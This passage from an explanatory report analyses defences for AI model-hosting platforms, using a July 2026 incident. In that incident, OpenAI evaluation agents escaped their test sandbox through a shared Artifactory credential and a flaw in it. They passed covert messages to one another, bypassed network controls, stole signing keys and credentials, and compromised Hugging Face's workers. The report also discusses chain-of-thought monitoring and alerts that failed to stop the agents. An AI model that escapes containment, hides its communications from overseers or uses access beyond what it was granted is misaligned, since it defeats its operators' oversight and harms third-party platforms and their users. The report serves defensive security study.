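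For most of Saturday, the agents were also moving slowly enough for people to respond, but nobody had been told to. The agents took between six and a half and 13 hours, depending on whose times are right, to get from first running code on a worker to having administrator rights on other clusters. A security team that received an urgent alert early in that period could have disconnected the workers.

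AI more clearly increased the number of attempts. Most of the 17,613 actions led nowhere, and by Hatagale's count only 56 sent out stolen data. A human team would have to decide whether each unpromising idea was worth an hour of someone's time, but the agents could try thousands and return to old ones when they learned something new. This made weaknesses that had survived because nobody had bothered to combine them more dangerous. Hugging Face similarly concluded that fast automated attacks make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

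Nobody has measured how large this effect was, because no human team has attacked the same systems under the same conditions. The case also involved unusually capable models with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. Hatagale suggests replaying the record of actions against a company's own monitoring and noting which action first triggers an alarm. For Hugging Face, a useful test would also have to check whether the alarm reaches a person.

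## How the layers of defence combine

Defence in depth means putting several different controls between an attacker and a target, so that the attacker has to get past all of them. Most of the controls described so far have failed in at least one documented case, so platform operators have to plan for what happens when one fails.

Layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose two scanners each catch 90% of malicious files. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of malicious files get past both. If both use the same list of forbidden names, they miss the same files, and 10% still get through. Real scanners can come close to the second case. All four that Liu and colleagues tested missed the attack on 19 of 22 loading routes. It is better to combine a scanner with a worker that has no internet access and no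 useful credentials, because hiding a function's name from the scanner does not give the code network access.

### What each layer does

The table assumes that the operator has set up each layer properly. "Prevents" means that the layer stops the attack, "limits" means that the attack succeeds but does less damage, and "reveals" means only that somebody may find out about the attack.

| Layer | Model file that carries code | Fake model, or update with a stolen token | Flaw in a worker or inference server | Escape to the host | Stolen platform credential |
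|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Prevents, except in Python files and templates | Limits | Limits, with fewer formats to parse | No effect | No effect |
| Safe loading | Prevents, unless the loader has a flaw | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scanning | Reveals, or prevents if the platform blocks flagged files | Reveals some fakes | Reveals known attack files | No effect | Reveals credentials left in public files |
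| Provenance | Reveals who published it | Prevents, if the user checks for the expected maker | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Isolation | Limits | Limits, if the user isolates the model | Limits | Prevents | No effect |
| Credential and network limits | Limits | Limits which models a token can change | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Detection and response | Reveals, then limits | Reveals, then limits | Reveals, then limits | Reveals, then limits | Reveals, then limits |

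No layer reliably prevents an attack through a flaw in the platform's own workers, because the workers have to open strangers' files and nobody can find every flaw in the software that opens them. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began this way. A format rule against HDF5's external storage would have stopped the first leak of secrets, but not the later attack through a template flaw, which let the agents run code. After that, only the last three layers could have contained them.

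### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a platform has three layers of defence that each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently of each other. The chance that one attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

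The calculation applies only to an attacker who changes something on each attempt, which AI agents can do easily. If the attacker sends the same file 1,000 times to a scanner that recognises it, every attempt will fail.

It also assumes that the attacker starts again from outside after each failure. An attacker who can keep each foothold needs an average of 10 tries per layer, or 30 to pass all three.

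| Layers, each stopping 90% of attempts | Average tries if the attacker has to start over | Average tries if the attacker keeps each foothold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

If one try in ten gets past each layer, an extra layer makes the attack ten times as long when attackers lose their foothold after a failed try, but adds only about ten tries when they keep it. Taking footholds away can therefore slow an attack more than adding a layer. A platform can do this by replacing each worker after one job and issuing credentials that expire within minutes. In July 2026, the agents kept their footholds. OpenAI reports that the agents installed a script on Hugging Face's workers that fetched new commands every five seconds.

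Detection can also remove an attacker who has already passed some of the layers. Suppose that each failed try has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. Each try then has a 10% chance of passing the layer and a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05) of ending the attack. The chance of passing the layer before an alarm is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%, and the chance of passing all three is 0.69³, or about 33%. If the alarm catches 20% of failed tries, the attacker's overall chance falls to about 5%. If there is no alarm, or nobody acts on it, an attacker who keeps trying always gets in eventually.

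### When one credential opens several layers

All these figures depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that in 2% of attacks the attacker obtains a credential that opens all three layers, and in the other 98% the attacker has to get past each layer separately. The overall chance of success is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 21 in 1,000, which is about 21 times the earlier figure. Improving each layer to stop 99% of attempts would hardly help, because the credential alone would still let 20 in 1,000 attacks through.

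Hugging Face's access broker had such a credential, which defeated both the separation between clusters and the permissions within each one.

OpenAI's test environment had a similar weakness, which helped the agents get out in the first place. Each test ran in its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI connected them to Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet. Many of the tests used the same Artifactory credential, so the agents could leave messages for one another in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. In late June they found a flaw that gave the shared credential administrator rights. Horatau observes that Artifactory could not tell the containers apart because they all logged in as the same user.

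OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests on 5 and 6 July, but the tests could still connect to Artifactory. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as an independent layer should. The agent then used another flaw in Artifactory to get around those controls. A shared service, like a shared credential, can thus make several layers fail together. To look for both risks, an operator can check, for each credential and shared service, which layers would fail if an attacker controlled it.

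### Detection

A platform needs records of what its workers do and of how anyone uses their credentials. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends alerts for four outcomes:

- A worker starts a program that it does not normally need, such as a command shell or a download tool.
- A process collects credentials from environment settings or cloud credential files.
- Someone uses a credential in an unusual way, for example from a new network or to list a cluster's secrets.
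- A recently created program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

The worker's own logs can show the first two, but the third requires the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud provider, which record requests to their control interfaces. A blocklist of known hostile addresses would have been a poor substitute in July, because the agents sent their commands through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face's own datasets.

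Alerts on unusual identity use are particularly valuable because they work however the attacker got the credential. The HDF5 leak did not require the worker to start a new program, so the first clear sign may have come only when the agents tried the stolen credentials. A preview worker makes a few kinds of request from a few places, so a request to list secrets stands out. These alerts work less well for accounts with broad duties, such as the storage driver account whose token the agents obtained.

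An alert of this kind also started OpenAI's response on 19 July, when its monitoring reported unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory. Two earlier alerts had not led to the same response. On 27 June, a tool reported a scan for open ports on the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the investigation found an unauthorised administrator. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the tests two days later.

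ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, cites Unit 42 research in which 75% of breaches had left warning signs in the logs. The signs were scattered across different tools, and nobody acted on them.

### Response time

ENISA also cites an industry estimate that attackers take a median of 72 minutes to go from initial access to data theft. It advises defenders to aim for detection and response times of under ten minutes each.

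Even that would have been too slow to stop the first leak at Hugging Face, which took three minutes. A fast response can contain the later stages of an attack, but only limiting what a worker holds can protect the first secrets.

OpenAI has set slower targets for monitoring its own models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying behaviour. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The two steps could take an hour, which is 12 minutes less than ENISA's 72-minute median. The comparison is rough, because ENISA's figure describes ordinary intrusions and OpenAI can stop its own experiments at any time. The rule's main strength is that it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the staff understood much of what was happening and let the test continue.

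An attack can finish before anyone approves a response. ENISA calls this problem the "Authority Gap" and discusses it mainly for software updates, where automatic installation is faster but may break a working system. The same reasoning applies to containment. A system can safely disconnect one preview worker without approval, because a false alarm only delays a preview. Shutting down a whole cluster affects many customers, so a person should normally decide, and the platform's operator should choose that person in advance.

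### Rebuilding and replacing secrets

To remove an intruder, defenders have to undo what it set up inside the system as well as close the flaw that let it in. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, shut down six of the models' pods and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the models had used for messages. A single missed account could have let the models back in, so OpenAI also began to rebuild the cluster, database and storage from scratch.

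A sensible order is to disconnect the affected machines, save the evidence, rebuild from clean copies and then replace every secret the old machines could read. If the operator puts new secrets on a machine the intruder still controls, the intruder gets those too. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

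Signing keys need particular care. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and a token-forging program that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. The new agents used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack.

Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise, but the timing is less certain than this suggests. OpenAI does not say when the agents left the material, and they stole a signing key on 13 July, a week after the clean-up. Either way, the copies would have been useless if OpenAI had already replaced the key, but it did not learn of the theft until its investigation after 19 July.

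### OpenAI's lessons and hardening plan

In its August report, OpenAI concludes that operators should protect each security objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. It advises them to assume that AI attackers will find unknown flaws and may attack the security controls themselves. It also warns that a secure system can become insecure through several small changes that each seem harmless. Operators should therefore keep using their own AI agents to test whether the most important barriers still work.

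OpenAI's plan for its research systems follows from these lessons:

- High-risk tests will have no route to the internet, whether direct or through another service. They may use only a store of saved web content.
- Untrusted code will run in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and another at the cluster.
- Supporting services such as package stores will be isolated, restricted or replaced. OpenAI has already removed Artifactory from the environment where the incident began.
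- Monitoring will include tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and regular tests of whether alarms work.
- Responders will have a tool for stopping a whole class of tests at once.

The second and third measures address the joint failure most directly. OpenAI had separate network controls in July, but there was a way around them through a shared service. Much of the plan was still under development in August, so it shows which measures OpenAI considers necessary but not whether they work.

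OpenAI also monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but was made in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if the staff had stopped the test. A hosting platform could not use this method against outside attackers, because it cannot see their models' reasoning. It also cannot cut off internet access for every customer, since many applications need it, but it could do so for its own preview and conversion workers.

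### Official guidance and binding rules

Governments have published much more advice than law on this subject. The most relevant document is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance on supply-chain risks that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued with seven other agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They updated it in March 2026. The agencies advise organisations to do the following:

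- Use file formats that cannot run code, and safe-loading settings, wherever possible.
- Treat everything from the web as untrusted, even though reputable suppliers reduce the risk.
- Test outside data on isolated systems before bringing it into internal ones.
- Keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved.
- Use scanners made for AI models, but assess them first, because their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

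The guidance is written for organisations that build or use AI systems, so it barely covers how a hub should isolate its customers. It is advisory, and the agencies let each organisation decide which measures to put first.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to open-source software in July 2026. If a model's developer has not disclosed its training data and process, CISA recommends treating the model like proprietary software of partly unknown origin and applying stricter controls, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Many well-known open models fall into this group. An executive order required CISA to write recommendations, but the agency only "encourages" federal agencies to follow them, according to CyberScoop.

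NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing more detailed lists of security controls for AI, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The series took this name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As of 20 October, NIST had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline, which gives 2027 as the target for finishing the series, if resources allow (NIST, 2026). In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a broader document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Inside Privacy notes that this profile builds on a voluntary framework.

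The EU's binding rules do not specifically address model hosting. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce serious risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. According to ENISA, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The requirement applies to the model's provider, so it does not obviously cover a platform that only stores other people's models.

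Two other EU laws may matter more to platforms. NIS2 sets security and incident-reporting duties for many important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Whether they apply depends on what a platform sells and how large it is. ENISA's recommendations are advisory, as are those in the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which covers technology suppliers in general.

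### Old formats or safer ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that safer formats and loading settings "rarely have significant downsides". This is true for most people publishing or choosing a new model, but less true for a hub that already holds years of older files. Some of those files are still popular and have no safetensors version, which is why Hugging Face continued to accept pickle in 2024.

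A hub could refuse new pickle uploads after a certain date, leave old files available with a warning, and convert the popular ones on isolated machines. Researchers could still reproduce old work, and the number of dangerous files would stop growing. Some developers would have to change their tools. A ban would not cover Python files or chat templates, and it would not have prevented the July intrusion, which did not begin with a pickle file.

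### Open uploads or verified publishers

Limiting uploads to verified publishers would make it harder for an attacker to return under a new name, as several did in 2026, but it would also exclude students, volunteers and researchers with good reasons to stay anonymous. Cable and Black, writing as CISA's leads on open-source security, said in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons* that open models have significant value for security, competition and innovation. Their argument is about publishing model weights, so it supports open hubs but doesn't settle whether they should allow anonymous uploads.

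Verification also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token to publish from a verified account. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found would have worked whether or not Hugging Face had checked their owners' identities.

A platform could let anyone upload but reserve some privileges for accounts with a verified identity or a long record. For example, new accounts might have to wait before their models could appear on the trending list. This delay would have made the fake Privacy Filter much less visible without preventing anyone from publishing a model. The platform would still have to isolate files uploaded by trusted accounts.

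### Stronger isolation or lower prices

Wiz advises against relying on containers alone, but this advice is expensive to follow for companies that sell short GPU jobs. Customers cannot easily see the difference in security, so a provider that pays for better isolation may look overpriced. Providers could at least state which kind of isolation each product uses.

The conflict is much weaker for a platform's own workers. Most dataset previews and file conversions do not need a GPU, so the platform can run them in micro virtual machines without the hardest technical problems or the largest costs. These workers also open files from anyone, often automatically, so they are a good place to spend money on isolation first. After the July incident, OpenAI similarly began requiring micro virtual machines for every job in the affected research environment.

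### The platform's duty or the user's

Some maintainers of loading libraries hold users responsible for security. Cable and Black place part of that responsibility on platforms, which they say should work towards the security principles for package registries that CISA developed with the open-source community. They also hold developers responsible for the safety of models whose training data the developers keep private.

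The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that contracts between customers and suppliers state who is responsible for which security tasks, because unclear responsibilities can leave gaps. This works for a company that pays for hosting, but someone who downloads a free model usually can't negotiate, so the platform's default settings matter more to them.

It seems fairest to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. That leaves the platform to block its workers from the metadata service and give its clusters separate credentials, since users can do neither. A platform cannot know which of two similarly named models a user meant to download, or whether the user will run a script from the model's description. But it can make the publisher's identity easy to see, and library developers can make the safer loading method the default.
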